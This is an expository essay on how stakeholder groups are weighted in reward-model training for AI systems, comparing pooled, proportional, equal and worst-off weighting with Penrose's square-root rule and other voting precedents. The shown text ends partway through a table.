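# Square-root weights, degressive seats and double majorities as models for weighting stakeholder groups in AI training

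## Weighting by people or by group

Companies train chatbots and other AI systems partly by asking people to compare answers and then pushing the system towards the answers they prefer. People's preferences often differ by country, religion, age or profession. A developer who merges judgments from several groups has to decide how much each group counts. A group of 36 million people could count nine times as much as a group of 4 million, in proportion to its size. The two groups could also count equally, or the larger could count for more, but less than nine times as much.

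Federations and international organisations faced this problem long before AI developers did. Their member states differ enormously in size, so politicians and mathematicians have devised rules that fall between counting people and counting states. These rules are obvious models to consider, but they were designed for parliaments and councils, which combine votes, while AI training usually combines scores.

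### How human judgments train a reward model

Between the human judgments and the finished system there is usually a reward model: a model that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, the reward, as an estimate of how good people would find the response. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the standard way to build one. Annotators, the people whom the developer recruits as judges, read a prompt with two responses and pick the better response. The developer then fits the reward model to a large pile of such choices, mostly with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Under that formula the probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the gap d between their rewards:

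probability = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

If two responses have the same reward, each is equally likely to be chosen. If their rewards differ by 1, the higher-reward response has a 73 per cent chance of being chosen, and if they differ by 2, an 88 per cent chance. The developer finds the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable, then trains the AI system to produce responses with high rewards, with a penalty that keeps it from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

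When people disagree, the reward is a compromise between their opinions. Suppose 70 per cent of annotators prefer the first of two responses and 30 per cent the second. The fitted gap is about 0.85 in favour of the first, and the opinion of the 30 per cent only makes that gap smaller. Halpern and colleagues point out that under strong training pressure even a small gap in reward moves a large share of the system's answers. The pooled data also contain no neutral "human preference". According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the fitted score depends on how the developer sampled people, on the assumed link between scores and choices, and on the loss function, which is the quantity minimised in fitting.

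Groups enter this procedure at three points, the first of which is the choice of whose judgments to collect. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) describes the ideal source as a "stakeholder population" of everyone the system will affect. Annotators are at best a sample of it. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) describe the usual annotator pools as convenience samples that over-represent some demographic groups and under-represent others. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how companies document their training, reports that the annotators for one 2022 project all lived in the United States, that 68 per cent were White, and that about 80 per cent were 45 or younger. Some developers now ask a wider public. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide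 and used their answers to revise its written rules for how its models should behave.

The make-up of the annotator pool already gives each group a weight, even if nobody chose those weights. If 80 of 100 annotators belong to one group and all the comparisons are pooled, that group has roughly 80 per cent of the weight, whatever its share of the wider population. Faster annotators also count for more, because they make more comparisons. Sana and colleagues remove that effect by dividing each person's contribution by the number of comparisons that person made, a correction they call "one person, one voice".

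Then the developer condenses each group's judgments into a single result. A majority label keeps only the answer that most members gave, while a group mean reward averages the members' scores and preserves the size of the majority. This choice alone can reverse an outcome. For example, suppose a group of 36 million people prefers response X to response Y by 55 to 45 per cent, a group of 9 million all prefer Y, and each group counts by its size. With majority labels, X wins by 36 million to 9 million. With means, if each person gives 1 to their preferred response and 0 to the other, Y wins, because 25.2 million of the 45 million people prefer it. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects take a majority vote among annotators before fitting the reward model, and discard the size of the majority as noise.

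The last step is to combine the groups. With group mean rewards, the combined reward of a response is group A's mean times group A's weight, plus group B's mean times group B's weight, and so on. A group's weight is the number that multiplies its score or vote at this step. The sum makes sense only if a point of reward means roughly the same thing in every group, which we can't assume. Sana and colleagues, who work with raw scores from many people, compare two scores only when the same person gave both at the same turn of a conversation.

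### Size-proportional and group-equal weighting

Imagine five groups, A to E, with 36, 25, 16, 9 and 4 million people, 90 million in all.

Under size-proportional weighting, each group's weight is proportional to its population, so A has 40 per cent of the total weight and E has 4.4 per cent. The per-person weight, which is a group's weight divided by its population, is the same for everyone. The weighted sum of group means therefore equals the plain average over all 90 million people. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives the general form: when groups do not overlap and together cover a population, the distribution of opinion in that population is the sum of the groups' distributions, each multiplied by the group's share of the people. So if the aim is to reproduce what a population thinks, each group's weight should be its population share. *Cultural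 Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (2026) surveyed people in 13 countries and used World Bank figures to reweight the answers by each country's population. The countries included India and the United Arab Emirates, and India has well over a hundred times as many people.

The objection to this weighting is that large groups can settle everything. A and B together hold 67.8 per cent of the weight, so whenever they agree and care about the matter as much as the others do, the views of C, D and E do not affect which response ranks first. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make a similar criticism of ordinary preference learning in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*. They argue that it often favours more widely held opinions and can leave the trained system biased towards some groups.

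Group-equal weighting gives every group the same weight whatever its population, here 20 per cent each. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how language models' agreement with rival political framings varies by language, weights all countries equally in its averages across the map, regardless of population or AI use. The complaint is now that people in small groups have too much weight. A person in E has nine times the weight of a person in A. If C, D and E agree, they hold 60 per cent of the weight with 29 million people, and they can override the other 61 million.

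Group-equal weighting also depends heavily on who draws the boundaries. Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, notes that with population weights, splitting a group into subgroups with equal average scores changes nothing. With equal weights, splitting A into two halves that think exactly alike makes six groups instead of five, and the people of the old A then hold a third of the weight instead of a fifth, though their views haven't changed.

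*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two weightings as ways to predict opinion. It had language models predict how each demographic group within 131 countries would answer survey questions, then combined the groups' predictions for each country. Equal weights came slightly closer to the real survey results than population weights did: the average distance from the true answers was 0.2757 against 0.2835 with one model, and 0.2869 against 0.2884 with another. Population shares are by definition the right weights for a national spread of opinion, but Wu and colleagues attribute the result to worse predictions for the groups with larger weights, whose errors equal weighting diluted. Their population weights were also approximations, built from separate statistics on age, religion, education and so on as if these were independent. The result is a useful warning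 about noisy estimates, but it has no bearing on whose judgments deserve to count.

### The exponent family

Size-proportional and group-equal weighting are the two ends of one family of rules. Let p be a group's population and let its weight be proportional to p raised to a power, the exponent alpha (α):

group weight ∝ pᵅ

With α = 1 the weight is proportional to population, and with α = 0 every group has the same weight, because any number to the power 0 is 1. Dividing by p gives the weight of each person:

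per-person weight ∝ pᵅ / p = pᵅ⁻¹

A group's total weight rises with its size when α is above 0, and its weight per person falls when α is below 1, because the power α − 1 is then negative. Rules with both properties are called degressive. Group A is nine times as large as group E, so a person in E has 9¹⁻ᵅ times the weight of a person in A. Under the square-root rule, where α is one half, a person in E has three times the weight.

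| Group | Population (millions) | Share of weight, α = 1 | Share of weight, α = ½ | Share of weight, α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| B | 25 | 27.8% | 25% | 20% |
| C | 16 | 17.8% | 20% | 20% |
| D | 9 | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| E | 4 | 4.4% | 10% | 20% |
| Weight of a person in E, relative to a person in A | | 1 | 3 | 9 |

The square roots of the five populations are 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2, which add up to 20, so the largest group's weight in the square-root column is 6/20, or 30 per cent.

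The exponent α can decide which response wins. Suppose A and B each rate response X one point above response Y, while C, D and E each rate Y one point above X. X wins with 67.8 per cent of the weight at α = 1 and with 55 per cent at α = 0.5, but loses with 40 per cent at α = 0. The winner changes at an exponent of about 0.33, so in this dispute the choice between 0.5 and 0.6 does not affect the result, but the choice between 0.3 and 0.4 does. An exponent between 0 and 1 also reduces the boundary problem but does not remove it. Under the square-root rule, splitting A into two like-minded halves raises its combined share of the weight from 30 to 37.7 per cent.

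Real institutions fall at various points along this line. Each American state has two seats in the Senate whatever its population, which is an exponent of 0. *On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations* (Kurz, Maaser and Napel, 2012) fitted the family to the voting weights that governments then had in the Council of the European Union and found an exponent of 0.47. Germany had 16.3 per cent of the Union's people and 8.4 per cent of the votes, while Malta had 0.1 per cent of the people and 0.8 per cent of the votes. For the European Parliament, *A power-weighted variant of the EU27 Cambridge Compromise* (Grimmett, Oelbermann and Pukelsheim, 2011) proposed giving every state a few seats and allocating the rest with an exponent below 1. *Power Compromise* (Pukelsheim and Grimmett, 2024) later set that exponent at 0.8095.

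A rule can also be degressive without an exponent. In the US Electoral College, each state has two votes plus a number roughly proportional to its population. According to Kurz and colleagues, California had 11.9 per cent of the people and 10.2 per cent of the votes, while Wyoming had 0.2 per cent of the people and 0.6 per cent of the votes. The two extra votes raise Wyoming's share of the votes, as a lower exponent would.

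### Weights and decisions

A weight rule fixes how much each group counts, and a decision rule turns the weighted votes or scores into an outcome. The same weights can have quite different effects under different decision rules. If one group has 51 votes and another has 49, the larger group decides every outcome under simple majority and the smaller one has no influence. If the same numbers are weights on group mean rewards, the smaller group affects every total almost as much as the larger one. The effect of the weights also depends on the threshold. With size-proportional weights, A and B together can pass a proposal without other groups under simple majority, but not if it needs three quarters of the weight.

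AI training involves a similar choice. In the dispute over X and Y, if groups are weighted by size, a system that always gives the response with the highest combined reward gives X every time. A system that answers in proportion to the weights gives X about two times in three and Y the rest of the time. Kim and colleagues' remedy keeps the population proportions and changes the step after the weighting, so that the system's behaviour reflects the spread of opinion instead of only the winning side.

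Three political precedents are relevant to the choice between weighting by people and by group. Lionel Penrose argued in 1946, during the debate over a successor to the League of Nations, that a country's voting power should grow with the square root of its population, because one voter's chance of deciding a national vote shrinks only in proportion to that square root. The European Parliament divides its seats degressively, so larger states have more seats but fewer per citizen. A double majority requires a proposal to win both a count weighted by population and a count of states. *National Representation in European Democracy* describes two-chamber legislatures as doing something similar, with each kind of representation in its own chamber.

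These rules have different justifications, and each is a useful precedent only where its justification applies. Penrose's argument for square-root weights concerns the probability that a single vote decides an outcome, and it assumes that votes come in blocs. Degressive seats rest on larger states' agreement to be under-represented so that smaller ones have a better voice. Double majorities guard against one kind of majority overruling the other. A developer who wants to use square-root weights for group rewards has to show that something in the way the rewards combine resembles a voter's chance of tipping a bloc. Otherwise, there is no more reason to choose an exponent of one half than 0.4 or 0.6.

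## How group weights arise in AI training today

Most developers collect comparisons from the annotators they have, pool them and fit one reward model. The group weights then depend on who happened to supply the comparisons, and few developers deliberately choose an exponent relating a group's weight to its size.

### Pooled comparisons

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, set out what pooling does when annotators come from several groups. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the training procedure described earlier.) Suppose a share s₁ of the comparisons comes from group 1, whose members prefer the first response with probability P₁, and so on for the other groups. The single reward model then fits

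pooled preference = s₁P₁ + s₂P₂ + …

Each group's weight is its share of the comparisons, regardless of its population, so a developer who buys the same number of comparisons from every group gives every group equal weight.

Chakraborty and colleagues prove a lower limit on the gap between the pooled reward and a group's own reward. This limit rises as the group's share shrinks and as its preferences become more distinctive. In a small demonstration, 80 per cent of the simulated annotators wanted cheerful film reviews and 20 per cent wanted short ones. The trained system wrote cheerful reviews that were longer than the minority wanted.

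For a larger test, Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators with different tastes. They fitted one reward model to the pooled choices and checked how often it predicted each group's preferences. The last column of the table shows the average of the two accuracies, weighted by group size.

| Larger group : smaller group | Accuracy for larger group | Accuracy for smaller group | Plain average | Average weighted by group size |
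|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 60.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 58.8% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 56.8% | 68.9% |

At 10 to 1, the pooled model scored the wrong response higher more than half the time for the smaller group, which is worse than guessing. Chakraborty and colleagues report overall accuracy as the plain average of the groups' accuracies, which falls by almost 12 points between the first row and the last. If the groups are weighted by size instead, overall accuracy does not fall. Anyone who tests a reward model on several groups has to choose group weights a second time, and here that choice determines whether pooling seems to do any overall harm.

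Equal numbers of comparisons do not guarantee equal weight either. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, show that a single fitted reward is a weighted average of individual people's preferences, in which undecided people count for more. If p is the probability that a person picks the first response of a pair, that person's weight is proportional to the average, over all pairs, of

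p × (1 − p)

The product of a person's probabilities of picking each side is 0.25 if they are evenly split, 0.0475 if they pick one side 95 per cent of the time, and 0.0099 at 99 per cent, about a twenty-fifth of the first figure. Aouad and colleagues derive this for the case in which differences between compared responses are normally distributed.

A reward model is fitted to match how often people choose each response, and that frequency can't exceed 100 per cent. A person who already picks X 99 times in 100 can hardly show a stronger preference, while a mild preference moves the frequencies almost in proportion to its strength. Suppose 70 per cent of people prefer X to Y by 1 point, and 30 per cent prefer Y by 10 points. On average Y is ahead by 2.3 points. But the first group picks X 73 per cent of the time and the second almost never does, so X wins 51 per cent of the comparisons and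 the fitted reward puts X slightly ahead. If the second group preferred Y by 100 points, X would still win. A group whose members have firm views on most of the compared pairs therefore counts for less than its share of the comparisons.

Whether this needs correcting depends on the aim. Aouad and colleagues want to recover the average strength of preference, which requires that one person's 10 points mean the same as another's. A developer who thinks an opinion should count once, however strongly someone holds it, may not mind the discount for strong views, though giving extra weight to indecision is hard to defend. Their remedy, the sign estimator, fits rewards that put as many recorded choices as possible in the right order, regardless of the margins, much as if each pair had a majority label. It ranks responses correctly if people's preferences are spread symmetrically around the average.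 In simulations with personas modelled on real people, it cut disagreement with the population's true preferences from 12 to 8 per cent. It wouldn't help the 30 per cent in the example, where opinion is lopsided and most choices still favour X.

### One reward model per group

Pooling throws away the record of who preferred what. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, keep that record and fit a separate reward for each party, which can be a person or a stakeholder group. They then score the trained system by what it is worth to each of the M parties, v₁ to v_M, and combine these values with a power mean:

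welfare = ((v₁ᵏ + v₂ᵏ + … + v_Mᵏ) / M)^(1/k)

With k = 1 this is the ordinary average. As k approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, also called Nash welfare, and as k falls towards minus infinity it becomes the value to the worst-off party. The power k controls how much extra attention goes to parties that do badly, while the exponent α controls how much a group's size counts. Size does not count in Zhong and colleagues' formula, because every party has a weight of 1/M. They call this "a modeling and normative choice" and note that other weights are possible, but do not analyse them.

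In one example, half of a population values three responses A, B and C at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half values them at 0, ½ and 1. If their comparisons are pooled, every pair ties, so a single reward model can't identify B as the compromise. Separate reward models for each half do show that B is the compromise, but averaging their rewards with equal weights still gives ½ for every response. A geometric mean or a worst-off rule selects B, because A and C are each worth nothing to one half. If the developer adds the rewards instead, no set of weights makes B the unique winner.

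Chakraborty and colleagues' own proposal, which gave their paper its name, was an early and influential version of the worst-off rule. Its objective is

choose the system that maximises the minimum, over groups, of (the group's average reward − a penalty for drifting from the original system)

Training repeatedly finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the system to increase that group's reward. That group has all the weight until another group has the lowest reward. The weights don't depend on group size or on how many groups agree. If the developer doesn't know which annotators belong together, a clustering procedure assigns each person to the reward model that best explains their choices, refits the models, and repeats until the assignments settle.

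To test the worst-off rule, Chakraborty and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Tulu 2, on simulated annotators and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of the untrained model on 50 prompts. For the smaller group, across three pairs of groups, training on a 10-to-1 pool won 45 to 46 per cent of the comparisons, while the worst-off rule won 56 to 60 per cent. This gap overstates the rule's advantage, because its reward models came from an even mix of the two groups. Compared with pooling at 1 to 1, the rule did better by 2 to 8 points for one group and by 1 to 2 points for the other, where 2 points is one prompt out of 50.

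Unlike a weighted sum, the worst-off rule also requires fixing the level of each group's rewards. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so a developer can add any constant to all of a group's rewards without contradicting any recorded choice. In a weighted sum, the constant shifts every response's score equally and the ranking stays the same. In a worst-off rule, it can change which group is at the bottom, and so which group has all the weight. Zhong and colleagues have the same difficulty with the geometric mean. They fix the constant by assumption and acknowledge that a different value could favour a different system. The choice of constant therefore partly determines the groups' weights, even though a worst-off rule appears to avoid setting them.

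The method works poorly when the group it was meant to protect is small. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes and found that the minority needed roughly 20 per cent of the data before its score came close to the majority's. Below that share, its reward model was too inaccurate, so the system trained heavily on a poor estimate of what the minority wanted.

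One solution is to write each group's reward as a mixture of a few common traits. Everyone's comparisons help to estimate the traits, and only the mixing proportions are specific to each group. The objective is still to raise the lowest group reward. When the minority supplied 1 per cent of the film-review data, its average score was 0.69 with shared traits and 0.59 without, against 0.81 for a system trained on the true rewards. On school mathematics problems, where the minority mainly wanted answers that ask guiding questions, its scores at 5 per cent of the data were 0.29 with shared traits and 0.14 without. The method without shared traits did better at 15 per cent (0.32 to 0.28) and 20 per cent (0.30 to 0.27), presumably because a group with enough data of its own gains little from traits estimated on other people's choices.

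Separate rewards also require more data and computation. Mukherjee and colleagues calculate that the extra data needed to identify the worst-off group can grow with the inverse fourth power of the gap between that group and the next, so halving the gap can require sixteen times as many comparisons. *MPO* (2025), which proposes a way to combine systems trained for different preferences with less computation, adds that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable and that fitting several reward models is computationally demanding.

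### Proportions without group labels

All of these methods need to know, or guess, who belongs to which group. Kim and colleagues avoid this by defining a group as the people who share a favourite response, and aim for a system that gives each response about as often as it is somebody's favourite. Comparisons do not reveal those shares exactly, but they set a ceiling on them. People whose favourite is X choose X in every comparison, so their share can't exceed X's lowest winning percentage against any rival. If u is that lowest percentage, the system gives response i with probability

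uᵢ / (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_M)

where M is now the number of candidate responses.

Suppose 50 per cent of people rank X first, then Y, then Z; 30 per cent rank Y first, then Z, then X; and 20 per cent rank Z first, then Y, then X. X wins half of its comparisons against each rival, so its ceiling is 0.5. Y ties with X and beats Z by 80 to 20, so its ceiling is also 0.5, and Z's is 0.2. The ceilings add up to 1.2, so the system divides each by 1.2 and chooses X and Y 42 per cent of the time each and Z 17 per cent. Supporters of X and Z get about 83 per cent of their proportional share, while supporters of Y get more than theirs because Y is everyone else's second choice. The result is exactly proportional with two responses but can be far from proportional with many. Kim and colleagues prove that with M responses, no method based on comparisons can guarantee every response more than 2/M of its proportional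 share, which is a fifth when there are ten.

The proportional rule was tested on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Standard training produced recommendations that beat a random choice 78 per cent of the time, but it never recommended at least one film that was somebody's favourite. The proportional rule beat a random choice 60 per cent of the time, and every film received at least 49 per cent of its proportional share. In a test with a 3-billion-parameter language model and invented questions about favourite colours, the rule raised the lowest share to 9 per cent, from zero under a standard method, but the win rate against the untrained model fell from 86 to 62 per cent. On ordinary instructions the differences were much smaller, partly because another AI model had to judge which group each answer would please.

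Each group's implied weight is proportional to its number of annotators, not to its share of the public the system will serve. If most annotators are White Americans, the system will reproduce the spread of opinion in that pool, whoever its users are.

### Panels chosen by lot

Sana and colleagues chose the pool of raters by algorithmic sortition, a procedure for drawing the members of citizens' assemblies by lot so that the panel resembles the public. They used PRISM, a public dataset of conversations in which 1,394 raters scored chatbot answers and gave details about themselves. They set quotas for US adults on age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status. Then they calculated a lottery over all panels of 145 raters that satisfy the quotas, setting the odds so that the rater least likely to be selected had as high a chance as possible.

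The lottery gives two ways to train. A "hard panel" draws one panel and discards everyone else's judgments. A "soft panel" keeps everyone and weights each rater by their probability of selection, π:

training loss = sum over raters of (π × the rater's average loss) / sum of all π

The loss measures how far the system is from agreeing with a rater's choices. A group's weight is the sum of its members' probabilities of selection, which equals the average number of seats it would hold on a panel. Because the quotas follow population figures, each category's share of the seats roughly matches its share of US adults. This weights groups by their size within a public the developer has specified, and the method would work equally well with different targets. The quotas apply to one attribute at a time, so they fix the weights of Catholics and of people under 30, but not the weight of Catholics under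 30.

An AI judge, GPT-5.2, ranked answers from the trained versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by how well they followed a set of publicly chosen principles. The hard panel's model beat the model trained on the full pool in 61.8 per cent of comparisons, and the soft panel's model beat it in 52.0 per cent. Sana and colleagues prove that the soft objective is exactly the average of the hard objective over all possible panels, so the ten-point gap must come from something other than the expected weights. The hard panel may have been a lucky draw, as they drew only one, or the training itself may explain the gap. The panel supplied 5,737 comparisons against 57,750 in the full pool, so the same number of training steps used each one about ten times as often. When Sana and colleagues trained the hard panel's model for fewer steps as a check, the models ranked in the same order, with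 somewhat smaller gaps. The soft result is the better guide to the effect of reweighting, which is small, though its 95 per cent interval of 50.6 to 53.4 per cent excludes an even split. That result also includes the effect of counting each rater equally, which the full-pool training did not do.

The panel was also less American than its quotas suggest. Only 56 of the 145 raters were in the United States, and 27 were in Britain. A British Catholic can fill a quota for American Catholics without sharing their opinions.

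### Public votes on a constitution

The principles in that test came from a 2023 experiment by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how they recruited 1,002 US adults, broadly representative by age, gender, income and region, to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The participants contributed 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation, and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online platform for large discussions. Anthropic then trained a model to follow the winning rules, its "constitution".

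Polis does not simply count votes. It groups people by how they voted, here into two opinion groups, and scores each statement by group-aware consensus:

consensus = P(agree in group 1) × P(agree in group 2) × …

The Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Polis, estimates the probability that a member of a group agrees with a statement as (agreements + 1) / (votes + 2), so a statement with no votes starts at one half. The product includes each group's probability once, whatever the group's size. Huang and colleagues report 708 people in one group and 386 in the other, although there were only 1,002 participants. Taken at face value, these figures mean that one vote in the smaller group moved its agreement rate 1.8 times as much as one vote in the larger group moved that group's rate. Every participant had an equal ability to express views and vote, as Huang and colleagues say, but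 the votes did not carry equal weight.

The product is also stricter than an average with equal weights. If 95 per cent of the larger group and 50 per cent of the smaller group agree with a statement, it scores 0.475, well below the cut-off of 0.723, although about 79 per cent of all participants agree. No statement could pass with less than 72.3 per cent agreement in either group, which comes close to requiring every group's approval. Anthropic's account of the experiment lists two of the excluded statements, one putting the common good above individual preferences and another putting individual liberty above collective welfare. Votes decided the outcome, but a large majority was not enough if it came mostly from one group. *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, a 2026 paper on AI and law, is therefore only partly right to describe the process as a kind of majority rule, in which principles chosen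 by most participants would govern.

The cut-off has no democratic basis. Huang and colleagues set it so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's existing one, because they wanted to change as little as possible in training. Whether a statement passes also depends on the number of groups. With two groups at 90 per cent agreement a statement scores 0.81 and passes, but with five such groups it would score 0.59 and fail. The scores affect only selection. Huang and colleagues considered using them to weight the principles during training but decided against it, so a statement that barely passed went into the constitution on the same terms as one that nearly everybody supported.

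### Measuring a group and giving it influence

A developer who hears that small groups are under-represented may collect more comparisons from them. The extra data makes the estimates of their preferences more accurate, but whether the groups also gain influence depends on how the developer then uses the data.

Survey statisticians set a group's sample size separately from its weight in the result. A national survey that must also report reliable figures for each province can't sample in proportion to population, because the smallest provinces would have too few respondents. One solution, called power allocation, makes each province's sample proportional to its population raised to a power between 0 and 1. This is the same formula as the exponent family, but here it sets the number of interviews. When statisticians calculate the national figure, they weight each province by its share of the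 population.

The table applies this to groups A to E from the earlier example, assuming a total of 10,000 independent comparisons and a nearly even split of opinion. The errors are standard errors in percentage points, and the last column assumes that the developer weights the groups by population after collecting the comparisons.

| Comparisons proportional to | From A | From E | Error for E alone | Error for the whole population |
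|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 4,000 | 444 | 2.4 | 0.50 |
| Square root of population | 3,000 | 1,000 | 1.6 | 0.52 |
| Nothing (equal numbers) | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1.1 | 0.59 |

Over-sampling E halves the error in its estimate and makes the overall figure only slightly worse, and E still has 4.4 per cent of the weight. But if the developer pools the comparisons and fits one reward model without reweighting, E's weight rises to 10 per cent in the second row and 20 per cent in the third. Sampling E more heavily to measure its views better then also gives it more influence. To prevent that, the developer can weight each comparison by the group's population share divided by its share of the data. With equal numbers of comparisons from each group, one from A counts double and one from E counts for about 0.22.

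The reverse mistake is to give a group influence without measuring it well. If E supplies only 444 comparisons but receives 20 per cent of the weight, its error of 2.4 points contributes about 0.5 points of error to the total, as much as the whole sampling error of a proportional survey. The problem was worse for the small minorities in Mukherjee and colleagues' work, because the worst-off rule could give all the weight to a group with very little data.

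Multilingual training is the closest equivalent in AI to weighting groups by a deliberately chosen exponent. The amount of available text differs enormously between languages, so developers often sample each language with a probability proportional to its amount of text raised to a power below 1. Google used a power of 0.3 for mT5, a 2020 model trained on text in 101 languages. Under that rule, a language with 1,000 times as much text as another appears about eight times as often. Developers don't reweight the languages afterwards, so each language's share of the samples is also its share of the training signal.

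The 0.3 exponent used for languages is a poor precedent for stakeholder weights. It is applied to the amount of text in each language, and a language with many speakers can have little text online. The exponent is meant to make the model competent in more languages, so developers can test several values and keep the one with the best balance of results. No comparable test exists for stakeholder groups, because they disagree about what a good result is. An exponent that improves the estimate of each group's reward may also be a poor choice for combining those rewards.

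No published method for training on human judgments appears to cite Penrose or work on degressive proportionality. The papers by Mukherjee, Kim and Sana and their colleagues cite work on voting and social choice, the theory of how to combine individual preferences into collective decisions, but nothing by Penrose. The explicit weights in these papers are equal, proportional or all on the worst-off group. Intermediate weights usually arise unintentionally, depending on who supplied the data. Whether square-root weights would suit these methods depends on what Penrose's argument was about.

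## Penrose's square-root rule

In 1946, when many people hoped that the new United Nations would grow into a world government, the British psychiatrist and geneticist Lionel Penrose asked how an assembly of nations should divide its votes. He assumed that each country's citizens would settle its position by majority, and that one spokesman would then cast all of the country's votes for that position. He wanted every citizen to have the same chance of changing the final outcome, whichever country they lived in. As Felsenthal and Machover (2004) recount in *Voting Power Measurement*, he concluded that each nation's voting power should be proportional to the square root of the number of people on its voting list.

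The rule is based on Penrose's measure of voting power, which was originally how far a voter's chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half. He used one half as the baseline because a voter whose vote never matters will still be on the winning side half the time by luck. The excess is half the probability that the voter is decisive, meaning that the others are so divided that this one vote settles the result. In 1952 he doubled the measure, which made power equal to the probability of being decisive. To calculate it, he assumed "random voting", in which everyone votes yes or no with equal probability, independently of everyone else, so all patterns of votes are equally likely.

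Few people noticed Penrose's work. John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, reinvented much of it in the 1960s, and the measure is now called Penrose-Banzhaf voting power. Researchers often rescale it so that the powers of all members add up to 100 per cent. This can mislead, because a member's share can fall even as their chance of being decisive rises. In a committee of three that needs all three votes, each member is decisive with probability 1/4 and has a third of the rescaled power. If a fourth member joins and three votes are still enough, each is decisive with probability 3/8 but has only a quarter of the rescaled power.

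### From one citizen to the assembly

A citizen's vote changes the outcome only if the rest of the country is tied, so that the vote settles the country's position, and the other countries are divided so that this country's block of votes settles the result.

For the first probability, take a country with an odd number of voters, N = 2j + 1. The 2j voters other than our citizen split evenly with probability

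P(tie) = (2j)! / (j! × j!) × (1/2)²ʲ

The fraction counts the ways of choosing which j people vote yes, and (1/2)²ʲ is the probability of each pattern. With three voters, the other two split evenly half the time, and with five voters the other four do so 3 times in 8. For large numbers, Stirling's approximation replaces n! by √(2πn) × (n/e)ⁿ. Most of the terms then cancel, which leaves

P(tie) ≈ 1 / √(πj) ≈ √(2 / (πN))

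The approximation is good even for small countries. With 101 voters, the exact probability is 7.96 per cent and the formula gives 7.94. In a country of 4 million voters, the chance is about 1 in 2,500, and in a country of 36 million it is about 1 in 7,500. The larger country has nine times as many voters, but each has a third of the chance. Życzkowski and Słomczyński (2011), in *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π*, compare the vote count to a particle that moves one step left or right at random. The particle's typical distance from its start grows with the square root of the number of steps, and its chance of being back there shrinks at the same rate.

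Now let ψ be the probability that the country's block is decisive in the assembly. Because votes in different countries are independent, the two probabilities multiply:

citizen's chance of changing the outcome = √(2 / (πN)) × ψ

For this product to be the same in every country, ψ must be proportional to √N, so that it cancels the square root in the citizen's chance.

Another argument, which Życzkowski and Słomczyński credit to Peter Morriss, leads to the same weights without using decisive votes. When a spokesman votes yes for the whole country, the citizens who wanted no cancel an equal number who wanted yes, so the real support behind the vote is the margin between them. If each of N citizens votes independently and is equally likely to choose yes or no, the average margin is √(2N/π). That is about 4,800 people in a country of 36 million and 1,600 in a country of 4 million. Weights proportional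 to these margins are therefore square-root weights, and under simple majority they minimise the average number of citizens who disagree with the result.

Życzkowski and Słomczyński illustrate this with a union of 100 million people: one country of 49 million, three of 16 million and three of 1 million. A proposal has 39 million supporters, made up of 25 million people in the largest country, a quarter of the people in each middle-sized country and two thirds of those in each of the smallest. It passes with 52 votes out of 100 if votes are proportional to population, but fails with 10 out of 22 under square-root weights. The example favours the rule, but square-root weights can also overrule a majority. If 19 million of a country's 36 million people support a proposal and everyone in a neighbouring country of 4 million opposes it, the larger country wins by 6 votes to 2, although 21 million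 of the 40 million people are opposed. No way of weighting blocks prevents every such result.

The rule uses the average margin, estimated from the population, because the assembly does not know the actual margin. If each spokesman reported it, the estimate would be unnecessary.

### The five groups under simple majority

Penrose's rule sets each group's voting power, but an assembly can only assign weights. Groups A to E from the earlier example, with 36, 25, 16, 9 and 4 million people, illustrate the difference. Suppose each group casts one block vote and a proposal needs more than half of the total weight.

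If groups A to E have size-proportional weights of 36, 25, 16, 9 and 4, a proposal needs more than 45 votes to pass. A is decisive in 11 of the 16 ways the other four groups can vote. In three of the other five, A's 36 votes are not enough, because no other group votes yes, or only D or only E does, and the total is at most 45. In the remaining two, B, C and D all vote yes and have at least 50 votes without A. By the same count, B and C are each decisive in 5 cases, D in 3 and E in 1.

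With square-root weights of 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2, a proposal needs more than 10 votes to pass. The groups are decisive in 9, 7, 5, 3 and 3, respectively, of the 16 ways the other four can vote. Each figure in the table is a group's probability of being decisive multiplied by a single citizen's chance of deciding the group's position.

| Group | Decisive patterns out of 16, population weights | Citizen's chance of changing the outcome, per million votes | Decisive patterns out of 16, square-root weights | Citizen's chance of changing the outcome, per million votes |
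|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 91.4 | 9 | 74.8 |
| B | 5 | 49.9 | 7 | 69.8 |
| C | 5 | 62.3 | 5 | 62.3 |
| D | 3 | 49.9 | 3 | 49.9 |
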